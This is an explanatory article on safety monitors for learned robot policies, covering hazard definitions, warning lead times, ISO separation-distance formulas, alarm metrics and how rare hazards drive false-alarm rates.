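# Anticipating hazards in robot safety monitoring, and the false alarms that follow when hazards are rare

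## What a robot safety monitor does

A robot safety monitor is software that estimates, while a robot works, how likely the robot's current or next movement is to injure someone or damage something. When the estimate gets too high, the monitor raises an alarm. It runs beside the program that moves the robot and can interrupt that program. Factories have long protected people with fences and scanners that stop a machine when somebody walks in. Monitors that predict harm matter more now because robots that learn their movements from data are starting to work without fences. Harmful events are rare, so even a monitor that seldom errs can still produce mostly false alarms.

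A household robot might carry a pot of hot soup from the stove to the table while a child plays on the kitchen floor. A learned controller, called the policy, moves the arm. Many current policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take in camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and an instruction such as "put the soup on the table", and output movements. Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) explain in *SAFE* that developers usually build a VLA by starting from a vision-language model (VLM), which takes in images and text and answers in text, and adding a part that produces motor commands. The policy issues these commands in action chunks, which NVIDIA's *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act* defines as short sequences of actions such as joint commands and gripper states. A chunk often lasts about a second. The robot carries out some or all of it and takes new images, and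 then the policy issues the next chunk.

Now the child gets up and runs toward the table, just as the policy proposes a chunk that swings the pot across the child's path. Before the arm moves, the monitor uses the images and the proposed commands to compute a risk score, say 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1. The designers have set the threshold at 0.5, so the score triggers an alarm. In response, the arm holds still with the gripper closed, and the policy plans again from a new image of the kitchen. If the child had stayed on the floor, the same chunk might have scored 0.1 and been carried out.

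*WAtcher* (Shan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) implements this loop for robot arms, both in simulation and on a real arm. The policy proposes a chunk of sixteen commands, and a small separate network scores it. If the score is below a threshold, the robot executes the chunk, though the real arm executes only the first eight commands before observing again. If the score is at or above the threshold, the robot makes a short, slow retreat instead. In simulation, the retreat leaves the gripper as it is and moves back toward the point where the last accepted chunk began, and three rejections in a row trigger a protective stop. The policy takes 92 milliseconds per decision and the check adds 32, which is a tolerable delay when a chunk lasts about a second.

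Other monitors run while the robot is moving. The one in *SAFE* updates its score throughout the attempt, and when the score crosses the threshold, the robot abandons the task or a person takes over. Both systems consist of a policy, a score, a threshold and a response, and a designer can get any one of these wrong even if the others are right.

### Hazard, failure and anomaly

Papers on robot monitoring use several words for trouble, sometimes interchangeably, but a monitor trained to score one kind of trouble may be useless for another.

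A hazard is an event or state in which the robot could injure someone or damage something. It can occur even when the robot does exactly what its operators asked. On 1 June 2026, a humanoid robot performing a kung-fu routine kicked a boy in the stomach at a Children's Day event in a botanical garden in Urumqi. Kowal (2026), in *Robot kopnął dziecko podczas pokazu*, reports that the robot, a Unitree G1 weighing more than 30 kilograms, was apparently following its programmed routine when the child came within reach. The organizers said the boy had no serious injuries.

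A robot fails when it does not complete its task, whether or not anyone is in danger. The robot maker Figure reported in September 2026 that its humanoids completed 56% of trials in 30 unfamiliar homes. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) lists the tasks as tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds. Figure counted a trial as a success only if the robot finished the whole task, so a half-folded towel was a failure even though it was unlikely to hurt anyone.

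An anomaly is an observation that departs from what was normal in the training data. If the family in the kitchen buys a striped tablecloth and no training image had similar stripes, a monitor that scores unfamiliarity will give the scene a high score, even though the robot sets the pot down as well as ever. Gu and colleagues make this objection to failure detectors that treat any departure from past successes as a failure. A robot that people buy for its ability to handle new tasks will encounter unfamiliar scenes all the time. A monitor that scores unfamiliarity can also miss a hazard. If the child plays next to the stove every evening, carrying hot soup past her may be normal in the recordings.

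The categories overlap, and a dropped pot of soup belongs to at least two of them. The results in *WAtcher* suggest that failure is not a good enough stand-in for hazard, even though failures are easy to label because someone only has to check whether the robot finished. Shan and colleagues ran their policy with no monitor in 80 randomized simulated scenes. A hazard occurred in 22 runs (27.5%), and the robot completed its task in 63 (78.8%). Those add up to 85, so at least five runs must have contained both a hazard and a completed task. In another 80 runs, in tidier scenes, at least six did. A monitor trained on the labels "succeeded" and "failed" would have learned to treat all eleven of these runs as good behavior.

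For this reason Shan and colleagues label their training data from physical events. A chunk counts as hazardous if, when the simulator or the robot executes it, the robot or something it holds strikes an object it should not touch, an object drops, a joint exceeds a motion limit, or a dangerous object gets too close to a living thing (a knife touching a person's hand, or a sharp object within 5 centimeters of a model animal). Near misses, intended grasps and task failures do not count by themselves. Leaving out near misses is debatable, since moving a pot within a centimeter of a child's head is dangerous even if it touches nothing. But the rule is explicit enough for another laboratory to apply.

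### Detection and anticipation

An alarm can also come at the wrong time. Detection means raising the alarm once the hazardous event has begun, and anticipation means raising it earlier, from the evidence available at that moment. The lead time is the interval between the alarm and the event, so an alarm that sounds when soup is already falling has no lead time. How much lead time a robot needs depends partly on how fast it can stop.

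In *SAFE*, Gu and colleagues plotted the internal signals of a VLA over the course of an attempt and found that signals from failing attempts gather in one region, which they call the "failure zone", even when the tasks differ. In one attempt, the signals stay outside that region until the robot drops a pot. An alarm at that point is early for the monitor's intended purpose, because the attempt is still running and the robot can stop or ask for help, but it is late for someone standing under the pot, which is already falling. The same alarm can anticipate a failure and only detect a hazard, so a claim that a monitor gives early warning means little unless it specifies which event the warning precedes.

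A monitor that checks a chunk before the robot executes it has to anticipate hazards, because none of the motion has happened yet. Checking one chunk at a time also limits how far ahead the monitor looks. In the tests in *WAtcher*, the monitor predicts whether a hazard will occur within the chunk, which lasts about one second, or whether an object will fall within half a second after the robot releases it. If a child is three seconds from the path of a pot, the correct answer for the chunk is still "safe".

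### Scoring the alarms

For each chunk it scores, a monitor either raises an alarm or does not, and the chunk is either hazardous or safe, so there are four possible outcomes. The counts below are made-up examples for a monitor that has scored 1,000 chunks.

| | Hazardous chunk | Safe chunk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 (true alarms) | 90 (false alarms) | 180 |
| No alarm | 10 (missed hazards) | 810 (correctly left alone) | 820 |
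| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The detection rate, also called the true-positive rate or recall, is the share of hazards that raise an alarm, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of safe cases that raise an alarm, here 90 of 900, or 10%. Precision is the share of alarms that are true, here 90 of 180, so when this monitor raises an alarm, the chance of a real hazard is one half. Precision falls as hazards get rarer, and they are far rarer in any kitchen than in this table.

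Plain accuracy, the share of all decisions that were correct, can't distinguish the monitor in the table from one that never raises an alarm. Both score 90%. The working monitor is right about 90 hazards and 810 safe chunks out of 1,000, while the silent one is right about all 900 safe chunks but misses every hazard. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by averaging the detection rate with the share of safe chunks left without an alarm. On that measure, the working monitor scores 90% and the silent one scores 50%, the same as random guessing.

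Shan and colleagues use balanced accuracy as their main measure because it does not depend on what share of the test cases are hazardous. This makes it a fair way to compare monitors across test sets, but it also means that the measure does not show how often the robot's owner will hear a false alarm. On their 300-question test, one trained version of the risk network caught 94 of 100 hazards and raised 10 false alarms on 200 safe chunks, for a false-alarm rate of 5% and a balanced accuracy of 94.5%. Its precision was about 90% (94 of 104 alarms were correct), but only because a third of the questions were hazardous by design.

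All these figures depend on where the designers put the threshold. Lowering it catches more hazards but also interrupts more safe motion. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) describes the scores without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen hazardous case scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. Suppose three hazardous chunks score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four safe ones score 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The 0.9 is higher than all four safe scores, and the 0.6 and 0.4 are each higher than three. The hazardous chunk therefore scores higher in ten of the twelve possible pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.83. Random scores would give 0.5 on average, and scores that rank every hazardous chunk above every safe one would give 1.

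*SAFE* reports its simulation results as AUROC, and its best version averaged 78% on tasks that were not in its training data, so a failed attempt outranked a successful one a little under four times in five. These are failures in the sense above, not hazards. A monitor with a good AUROC can still be bad, because AUROC averages over every possible threshold, including ones that would stop the robot every few seconds. A household would tolerate only thresholds with very few false alarms, and two monitors with the same AUROC can differ a great deal at those thresholds.

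A false-alarm rate also depends on the unit it is measured over. *WAtcher* measures it per chunk. *SAFE* measures it per episode, or whole attempt at a task, and counts a successful attempt as a false alarm if the monitor raises an alarm at any point. Suppose a successful attempt to carry the pot to the table takes ten chunks, all of them safe, and the monitor raises a false alarm on 1% of safe chunks. If the errors are independent, the same monitor's false-alarm rate per episode is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or nearly 10%.

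Using the table also requires knowing which column a chunk belongs in. Shan and colleagues find out by executing every candidate, mostly in simulation, where dropping things does no harm. In a real kitchen, if an alarm stops the arm before the pot swings, nobody learns for certain whether the pot would have hit the child.

### Beyond the fence

On 10 November 2026 Google DeepMind introduced a VLA that *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) describes as the company's most capable. In a proof of concept on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, Apollo 2 humanoids picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and placed them in sequence for assembly, with a 96% success rate. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), notes that the company did not disclose the number of trials. It also reports that one model kept track of the overall job while the VLA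 controlled the arms and hands. Robots are also moving into public places. Counterpoint Research put humanoid shipments in the third quarter of 2026 above 16,000, according to the industry site HumanoidMegaHub, with theme parks, shops and public venues accounting for most of the growth.

A fence protects people without predicting what the robot will do next, as does a scanner that stops the arm when somebody crosses a line on the floor. They work because nobody should be near the arm while it moves. In the kitchen, the child is allowed to be near the robot, and a robot that stopped whenever she came within two meters would rarely deliver the soup. An older industrial arm also repeats a path that an engineer has inspected, whereas a learned policy generates a new motion every second or so that nobody has checked in advance.

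One also cannot count on the policy to have learned caution by itself. Shan and colleagues point out that policies learn from demonstrations that rarely contain collisions, slips or drops, and that the training never grades the policy on risk. The danger of a movement also depends on the scene, so a chunk of actions that is harmless in one layout can cause a collision in another. Safety standards do not yet fill the gap. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that key standards were adapting more slowly than the technology was developing.

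Conventional engineering can prevent some hazards without any learning. If the computer has the exact shape and position of everything in the scene, it can calculate whether a planned motion will hit something. Shan and colleagues gave a check of this kind perfect geometric information and ran it over 400 simulated trials. Trials with unintended contacts fell from 52 to 11, but trials in which an object dropped or lost its support fell only from 56 to 49, since a pot can slide out of a gripper without the arm coming near anything it should avoid. Their learned monitor, rejecting the same share of chunks, reduced the latter number to 25.

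## Defining the hazard and the deadline for a warning

Before designers can train or test a monitor, they have to write down which physical events count as hazards and how early a warning must come to be useful. If the definitions are vague, two people will label the same recording differently. Without a deadline, a monitor can score well with alarms that come too late for the robot to stop.

### Which events count

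"The robot moved dangerously near the child" is a poor rule, because people disagree about what is dangerous. "The pot touched the child" is better, because a recording can settle it. Rules for the soup-carrying robot might look like this, with made-up thresholds:

| Event | Counts as a hazard | Does not count |
|---|---|---|
| Unintended contact | The robot or its load touches a person, or an object that is not part of the task | The gripper closes on the pot; a person takes a plate that the robot holds out |
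| Dropped object | An object leaves the gripper and falls more than 2 cm | The robot sets the pot down |
| Blade near a hand | A knife in the gripper comes within 10 cm of bare skin | A knife lies on the counter while the arm works elsewhere |
| Hot liquid | Liquid above 50 °C leaves its container | Soup sloshes but stays in the pot |

Labelers can apply a rule only to what the recording contains. Ordinary video does not show how hot soup is, so labelers need a temperature log or a convention that anything from a lit stove counts as hot. The rule should also specify when the event starts, for instance at the first frame that meets the condition, because designers measure lead time back from that moment.

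When hazards are rare, two people labeling the same clips can agree on most of them even if the rule for identifying hazards is bad. Suppose each person labels the same 100 clips and marks five as hazardous. If they mark entirely different clips, they still agree on the other 90, for 90% agreement. A better measure is the share of clips marked by at least one person that both marked, which here is 0 out of 10.

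Near misses are the hardest events to classify, and Shan and colleagues leave them out. Sampieri, D'Amely di Melendugno and colleagues (2022), in *Pose Forecasting in Industrial Human-Robot Collaboration*, instead count a collision whenever any limb comes within 13 cm of any part of the robot for at least one video frame (40 milliseconds). A program can apply this rule without human judgment. The researchers filmed 20 people working at a small bench beside a robot arm and collected 226 collisions. To check that the rule was not triggered too easily, they included a task in which people hammered a metal plate held by the robot, so that their arms kept coming close to the robot's arm without hitting it.

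A distance rule can count harmless events as collisions. In one of the other tasks, people's arms often passed within a few centimeters of the robot, and the 13 cm rule, read literally, makes each such pass a collision. The rule also makes the deadline for a warning earlier. If a hand and a robot arm approach each other at 1 m/s, they cross the 13 cm line 0.13 seconds before they touch, so the same alarm has 0.13 seconds less lead time than under a rule that waits for contact. If near misses have their own label, designers can count them or leave them out later without watching the recordings again.

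### The latest useful warning

The point of no return is the last moment at which the robot's response can still prevent the harm. It falls between the first visible sign of the hazard and the harm itself. In the kitchen, the first sign might be the child getting to her feet. If the arm needs 0.4 seconds to brake, the point of no return comes roughly 0.4 seconds before the pot would hit her. If the pot instead slips from a gripper 90 cm above the floor, it lands 0.43 seconds later. The arm can do little in that time, so the robot has to respond before the slip.

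The robot also needs time to capture an image, process it, and send the alarm to the motor controller. Subtracting these delays from the point of no return gives the latest moment at which evidence of the hazard is still useful. Tests on recorded video can hide part of the delay. If the test software stamps each alarm with the time of the frame that triggered it, a model that takes two seconds to answer is recorded as having the same lead time as one that answers at once.

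Suppose a mobile arm is rolling down an aisle at 1 m/s while a person walks toward it. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) gives realistic values for a ceiling-mounted arm that can also be used here: a walking speed of 1.6 m/s, a reaction time of 0.15 seconds, braking at 2.5 m/s² and a safety margin of 0.25 m. The reaction time might consist of 0.04 seconds for the camera, 0.08 for computing and 0.03 for communication.

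Braking from 1 m/s takes 0.4 seconds, so the robot comes to rest 0.55 seconds after the camera starts to capture the decisive image. It covers 0.15 m before the brakes start and 0.20 m while braking. The person covers 1.6 × 0.55 = 0.88 m. With the margin, the two need a gap of 0.15 + 0.20 + 0.88 + 0.25 = 1.48 m. If the person first comes into view 4 m away, events run as follows:

| Time | Gap | Event |
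|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 4.00 m | The person comes into view |
| 0.97 s | 1.48 m | Last chance to start capturing a useful image |
| 1.12 s | 1.09 m | The brakes start |
| 1.52 s | 0.25 m | The robot is at rest |
| 1.54 s | 0 m | Contact, if the robot had not braked |

The monitor has 0.97 seconds to recognize the danger. If the person steps out of a doorway 2 m ahead, it has 0.2 seconds. If the doorway is 1.2 m ahead, no monitor can warn in time, so the robot should slow to about 0.75 m/s before reaching the door.

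The robot and the person keep moving during any delay, so at a closing speed of 2.6 m/s, every extra tenth of a second adds 26 cm to the required gap. A monitor that checks each action chunk only before the robot executes it won't detect a person who appears just after the check. If the next check comes a full second later, the required gap grows from 1.48 m to 4.08 m. The required gap also depends on what the robot is carrying. Braking at 2.5 m/s² tilts the surface of a pot of soup by about 14 degrees, and a robot that brakes at 0.5 m/s² to avoid a spill needs a gap of 4.84 m.

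### The separation distance in machine safety

Engineers have done this sum for decades to decide how far from a machine to place a light curtain or scanner. The current rules are in ISO 13855, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Its third edition, *Safety of machinery — Positioning of safeguards* (2024), defines the separation distance as the minimum distance between a protective device and the hazard zone that keeps people from reaching the danger before it has stopped. The safety-equipment maker Pilz, in *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, gives the formula for a fixed machine as

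S = (K × T) + DDS + Z

and adds a term, SM, for a hazard that itself moves, when nobody knows which direction the person will come from. Applied to the mobile arm, the terms are:

| Term | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| K | Approach speed: 1,600 mm/s for walking, 2,000 mm/s for a reaching arm | 1,600 mm/s |
| T | Time from the sensor's response until the machine is safe | 0.55 s, so K × T = 880 mm |
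| SM | Distance that the hazard moves during T | 350 mm |
| DDS | Distance that a body part can get past the device before the device responds | 250 mm together with Z |
| Z | Additions for measurement error, weakening brakes and similar effects | See DDS |

The total is again 1,480 mm. SM equals v0 × T − (d/2) × tm² + (a/2) × t². Here v0 is the robot's starting speed, d is its deceleration, tm is its braking time, a is any acceleration still under way, and t is the response time of the safety controls. With no acceleration, SM is 550 − 200 = 350 mm. Engineers can either calculate T or measure it, in which case they must use the worst of ten results.

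Speed and separation monitoring applies the same reasoning continuously. Instead of fixing the robot's speed and calculating a distance, the controller measures the distance and calculates the highest speed from which the robot could still stop in time. Parma and colleagues give the usual version, which in simpler letters is

v = √(h² + (aR)² + 2a(D − C)) − aR − h

where h is the person's speed toward the robot, a the braking deceleration, R the reaction time, D the current distance and C the margin. With the values above, the robot may move at 1 m/s when the person is 1.48 m away and at 0.56 m/s when the person is 1 m away. At 0.49 m it must stand still.

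Many factory cells use a coarser version. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes such cells, in which a laser scanner monitors two fields around the arm. The arm slows steadily as a person crosses the outer warning field and stops when the person enters the inner protective field.

The guarantee covers only the robot's motion, so in the example the person can still walk into the stationary robot 0.16 seconds after it stops. ISO 13855 also does not cover running, jumping or falling, and it applies only to people aged 14 and over. If a child runs at 3 m/s, the gap in the example grows to 2.25 m.

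### Forecasting where people will go

The formula already includes a forecast that the person will head straight for the robot at walking speed. This forecast is usually wrong. Someone who passes 1 m to the side of the robot is in no danger, yet a controller that measures only distance and assumes the worst will cut the robot's speed nearly in half, which is in effect a false alarm. A better forecast of the person's path could avoid many of these slowdowns.

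Parma and colleagues tested a modest forecast, in which the controller estimates the person's current speed and acceleration, then calculates how small the gap would become if the robot started braking now. The arm may keep moving as long as that gap stays above the margin. In a simulated 15,000 seconds of picking and placing, an arm under the usual rule completed 41 laps, or about one every six minutes. Two controllers that used the forecast completed 789 and 994 laps. The faster one swerved so much that it reached only 63% of its target points, compared with 93% for the other and 100% under the usual rule.

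Not all of the nineteenfold gain came from the forecast. The controllers with forecasts could also leave the planned path to get around the person, while the one without could only slow down or stop. All three ran against the same recording of a person, who could not react to the arm.

In a test on a real arm, the forecast sometimes lagged behind the person. When it did, the arm was still moving toward the person after the predicted gap had fallen below the margin, and it needed a moment to brake or reverse. Parma and colleagues suggest a larger margin, but that also brings back some of the stops that the forecast removed. The controller's calculations overran their 2-millisecond limit in 0.0004% of cycles, or about seven times an hour at 500 cycles a second, and each time the controller repeated its previous command.

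Learned models predict further ahead. The network that Sampieri and colleagues trained uses 0.4 seconds of a person's movement to predict the positions of the joints over the next second. Its average error was 49 mm at 0.4 seconds and 85 mm at one second. Assuming that the person would freeze gave an error of 111 mm at one second, so the network reduced the error by less than a quarter. The error for the right hand, which most of the work depended on, was 126 mm, almost as large as the 130 mm that defined a collision.

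Sampieri and colleagues then compared the predicted body positions with the arm's known path to forecast collisions. On recordings of two people with 21 collisions, the forecasts caught 54% of the collisions with 84% precision. Another network caught 61%, but with 68% precision. Forecasting was easier here than it would be in a kitchen. The dataset contains about one collision per minute of video, far more than any workplace would accept, and this high rate raises the precision. The arm also followed a script, whereas a learned policy fixes its motion only one chunk ahead. Widening the 13 cm threshold to allow for forecast error would catch more collisions, but it would also stop the arm during a good deal of ordinary work, because people at this bench often worked within a few centimeters of the arm.

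Looking ten seconds ahead means predicting actions, such as opening a cupboard or sitting down, rather than joint positions. Wen, Zhang and Chew (2026), in *Anticipating daily human actions*, tried this with recordings of people in kitchens. In ten-second windows taken at regular intervals, a single common action could account for up to 80% of the data, so a model that always predicted that action would have looked deceptively good. They sampled rarer actions more densely to compensate, but they also cut the list of actions from 82 to 34, largely because the others were too rare or too brief to learn from. A child's dash across the kitchen is also rare and brief, so it could be hard to learn for the same reasons.

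### What the standards require

The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218. Its February 2025 edition was the first major revision since 2011, according to Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* (2025). *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the two editions. The new one incorporates ISO/TS 15066, the earlier specification for robots that share space with people, and treats speed and separation monitoring as a safety function of the robot. It also adds functions that limit stopping time and stopping distance. Without such limits, a heavier load or a faster motion could make the T in the formula too small.

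A safety function must also be reliable. For most robots, the new edition requires performance level d, which corresponds to less than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation. Level b, less than one per 100,000 hours, is enough for robots whose moving arm weighs at most 10 kg, exerts at most 50 newtons and moves no faster than 250 mm/s.

Household products and service robots that deal with the public fall under ISO 13482, not ISO 10218. The current edition of ISO 13482 dates from 2014. Its replacement, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, sets requirements for physical contact between robots and people. It entered the formal approval stage in July 2025, and ISO still listed it there in June 2026.

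Robots that balance pose a different problem, because the usual emergency stop cuts the power and makes them fall over. Agility Robotics gave its humanoid Digit a stop that keeps the motors powered until the robot has slowed down, according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*. The planned standard for such robots, ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, was a committee draft open for consultation in June 2026. Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* gives a July 2025 start and a three-year timeline for the work, which points to completion in 2028. The standard will apply only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public.

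China may act sooner. 周 and 张 (2026) report in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* that on 2 December 2026 the industry ministry announced a consultation on plans for nine mandatory humanoid standards, including one each on mechanical and electrical safety. The consultation runs until 9 December and is about whether to start the projects, so finished requirements will take more time.

A learned monitor is a poor candidate for the safety function itself. Engineers reach performance level d with redundant, self-testing circuits built from parts with known failure rates, and they check a scanner by placing a specified test object in its field. No comparable test object exists for "a situation in which the soup will spill". The risk network in *WAtcher* missed 6 of 100 hazards in a test. A scanner that overlooked 6 of every 100 people would never pass, though the network's miss rate does not translate into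 a performance level because it measures wrong judgments rather than equipment failures.

The usual solution is to let the monitor slow or stop the robot but never raise the speed limit that the safety function sets. The safety function then still stops the arm if the monitor misses a person, and the robot usually just loses time if the monitor raises a false alarm. This is also the cautious way to use motion forecasts, although it gives up the extra laps that Parma and colleagues gained by letting a forecast relax the worst-case rule.

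In a home, the safety function often has to permit contact because people are almost always nearby. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) explains that power and force limiting does this by keeping the robot slow enough that a collision transfers only a tolerable amount of energy. Sampieri and colleagues, who expected collisions, limited every part of their robot arm to 200 mm/s. But a gentle bump from a gripper holding a knife or a pot of hot soup can still injure someone. Separation distances don't help much either, because ISO 13855 excludes heat, ejected fluids and falls caused by gravity. For these hazards, the learned monitor may have no safety-rated function to back it up, so a spill it misses could reach a child.

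## Estimating how rare hazards are and what that does to alarms

A monitor that is the only protection against a spill ought to raise an alarm on slight evidence, so people near the robot will hear false alarms. The number of false alarms for each real one depends heavily on the base rate, the share of decisions, episodes or hours in which a hazard occurs. The same monitor can be right in nine of ten alarms in a laboratory test but in only one of several thousand in a kitchen, where hazards are much rarer.

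### One monitor at three base rates

The risk network that Shan and colleagues built for *WAtcher* was tested on 1,352 cases, 613 of them hazardous. It caught 92.5% of the hazards and raised false alarms on 8.1% of the safe cases. That makes about 567 true alarms and 60 false ones, so 90% of the alarms were true.

Suppose a monitor with the same two rates watches a kitchen robot, and one decision in 1,000 is hazardous. In 100,000 decisions there are 100 hazards, and the monitor catches 92 or 93 of them. The other 99,900 decisions are safe, but 8.1% of them trigger an alarm, producing 8,092 false alarms. About 1.1% of all alarms are therefore true. If one decision in 100,000 is hazardous, that share drops to about 0.01%.

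| | Test set | 1 hazard in 1,000 | 1 hazard in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 1,352 | 100,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Hazards | 613 | 100 | 100 |
| True alarms | 567 | 92.5 | 92.5 |
| False alarms | 60 | 8,092 | 809,992 |
| Precision | 90% | 1.1% | 0.01% |
| Alarms per true alarm | 1.1 | 88 | 8,758 |

The monitor's balanced accuracy is 92.2% in all three columns. Only the supply of safe decisions has changed.

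To turn the counts into a formula, call the detection rate d, the false-alarm rate f and the base rate p. Out of N decisions, Np are hazardous and N(1 − p) are safe. The monitor raises Npd true alarms and N(1 − p)f false ones. The share of true alarms, or precision, no longer depends on N:

precision = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

With p = 0.001, the formula gives 0.000925 / (0.000925 + 0.080919), or 1.13%. The formula is a form of Bayes' rule. A laboratory can measure the probability of an alarm given a hazard, and Bayes' rule converts that into the probability of a hazard given an alarm, which is what someone who hears the alarm wants to know.

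Dividing the true alarms by the false ones gives a version that is easier to do in one's head:

true alarms / false alarms = p/(1 − p) × d/f

An alarm multiplies the odds of a hazard by the factor d/f, which depends only on the monitor and here is 0.925/0.081, or 11.4. On the test set, the odds rise from 613 to 739 before an alarm to about 9.5 to 1 after it. In a kitchen with one hazard in 1,000 decisions, they rise from 1 to 999 to only about 1 to 87. The alarm is still informative, but hazards are so rare there that the robot's motion is almost certainly safe even after an alarm. When the monitor stays silent, the chance of a hazard falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 12,000.

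Engineers in other fields described this problem long before robots had monitors trained on data. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, argued that collisions are so rare that only a small proportion of a car's collision alarms would be true, even with a sensitive system that has a low false-alarm rate. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, analyzed the problem numerically for software that looks for break-ins on a computer network. People commit the base-rate fallacy when they ignore how common something is in judging how likely it is in a particular case. For example, if a medical test is 99% accurate and one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

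Axelsson's example network writes a million log entries a day. Two attempted break-ins a day affect ten entries each, so the base rate is 2 in 100,000. If the software raises 100 false alarms a day, at most 2 of every 102 alarms are real. Axelsson expected the person in charge of security to stop caring about the alarms well before that point.

### Catching more hazards or raising fewer false alarms

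A team with time to improve only one of the two rates gets far more precision from the false-alarm rate. At one hazard in 1,000 decisions, the options look like this:

| Version of the monitor | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| As tested | 92.5% | 8.1% | 1.1% |
| Catches every hazard | 100% | 8.1% | 1.2% |
| Half the false alarms | 92.5% | 4.05% | 2.2% |
| A tenth of the false alarms | 92.5% | 0.81% | 10% |
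| A hundredth of the false alarms | 92.5% | 0.081% | 53% |
| A hundredth of the false alarms, but misses half the hazards | 50% | 0.081% | 38% |

Raising the detection rate from 92.5% to 100% would multiply the odds that an alarm is real by only 1.08. The false-alarm rate can be improved much further, and each tenfold cut multiplies those odds by ten. Axelsson likewise found that, with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, lowering the detection rate from 100% to 70% reduced precision only from 66% to 58%.

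The formula implies that half of the alarms are true when the false-alarm rate roughly equals the base rate times the detection rate. For the example monitor, that means a false-alarm rate of about 0.09% at one hazard in 1,000 decisions, and about 0.0009% at one in 100,000.

Missed hazards still matter, because a monitor that misses half of them leaves the child unprotected in those cases, however believable its alarms are. Raising recall from 92.5% to 100% would eliminate every miss, even though it would barely change the precision.

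### Rates per decision, episode and hour

With a false-alarm rate of 8.1%, a monitor that makes one decision a second, nearly all in safe conditions, raises about 290 false alarms an hour, or one every 12 seconds. An eight-hour shift has 28,800 decisions and would produce more than 2,300 false alarms. To raise only one per shift, the monitor would need a false-alarm rate of 1/28,800, or about 0.0035%, which is some 2,300 times lower than 8.1%.

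Even one false alarm per shift might be too many. At one hazard in 100,000 decisions, a hazard occurs about every 28 hours, so a shift contains 0.29 hazards on average, and the monitor catches 0.27 of them. With one false alarm per shift, about 21% of the alarms are true.

The conversions are short, but they rest on different assumptions:

| Conversion | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to hour | Multiply by the decisions per hour | 8.1% × 3,600 = 292 an hour |
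| Hour to decision | Divide by the decisions per hour | 0.125 an hour ÷ 3,600 = 0.0035% |
| Decision to episode of n decisions | 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ | 8.1% over 30 decisions: 92% |
| Episode to decision | 1 − (1 − F)^(1/n), where F is the rate per episode | 5% over 30 decisions: 0.17% |

Multiplying or dividing by the number of decisions per hour gives the right average whether or not one error makes the next more likely. The rules for episodes work only if an error on one decision doesn't make an error on the next more likely. On a robot it usually does, because two images taken a second apart show nearly the same kitchen, and whatever caused the error in one is usually still there in the other.

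Suppose steam from the pot occasionally blurs the camera, and each time the monitor raises false alarms for 20 seconds. It still averages 292 false alarms an hour, but they now come in about 15 bursts. If the bursts start at random, only about 18% of safe 30-second episodes contain a false alarm. Treating the false alarms as independent gives 92%, which greatly overstates how many episodes they disturb and hides how long each disturbance lasts. A camera that takes 30 images a second would produce thirty times as many false alarms, but probably in much the same 15 bursts.

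The real-robot trials of Shan and colleagues show that converting a per-decision error rate into a per-run false alarm rate can give a result that is far off. In 60 runs with no obstacle in the way, their monitor raised 3 false alarms, which is 5% of runs if each alarm fell in a different run. If errors were independent and occurred in 8.1% of decisions, 57% of runs, or about 34 of the 60, would have contained a false alarm even with only ten decisions per run. Correlated errors may explain part of the gap. But the scenes were easier than the test set, and the team had adapted the network with data from that robot, so the count can't show how much each cause contributed.

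Assuming independence also makes a monitor look better at catching hazards than it is. If a hazard is visible for three decisions and the monitor has a 7.5% chance of missing it at each one, the independent calculation gives a 0.04% chance of missing it all three times. But if the gripper hides the child's hand from the camera at one decision, it probably does so at all three, and the chance of missing the hazard entirely stays near 7.5%. Requiring three alarms in a row before the robot reacts also helps less than the independent calculation predicts. By that calculation, the false-alarm rate falls from 8.1% to 0.05%. But if the false alarms come from 20-second bursts of steam, the rule removes only the first two alarms of each burst, and the rate falls only to 7.3%.

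Precision depends on whether one counts individual decisions or bursts of alarms. At one hazard in 1,000 decisions, 1.1% of the decisions that raise an alarm are hazardous. If each hazard lasts a single decision, the monitor catches 3.3 hazards an hour and produces about 15 bursts of false alarms, so about 19% of alarms are true for someone who hears each burst as one alarm. Axelsson called this the unit-of-analysis problem and treated ten log entries as one event, though he conceded that this somewhat avoided the issue. A robotics team can merge alarms that come within a few seconds of each other, as long as it counts hazards the same way and states this when reporting the result.

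### What injury records contain

The formula also needs a base rate, and good figures for robots are scarce. Official injury records include only events that hurt someone badly enough to require a report.

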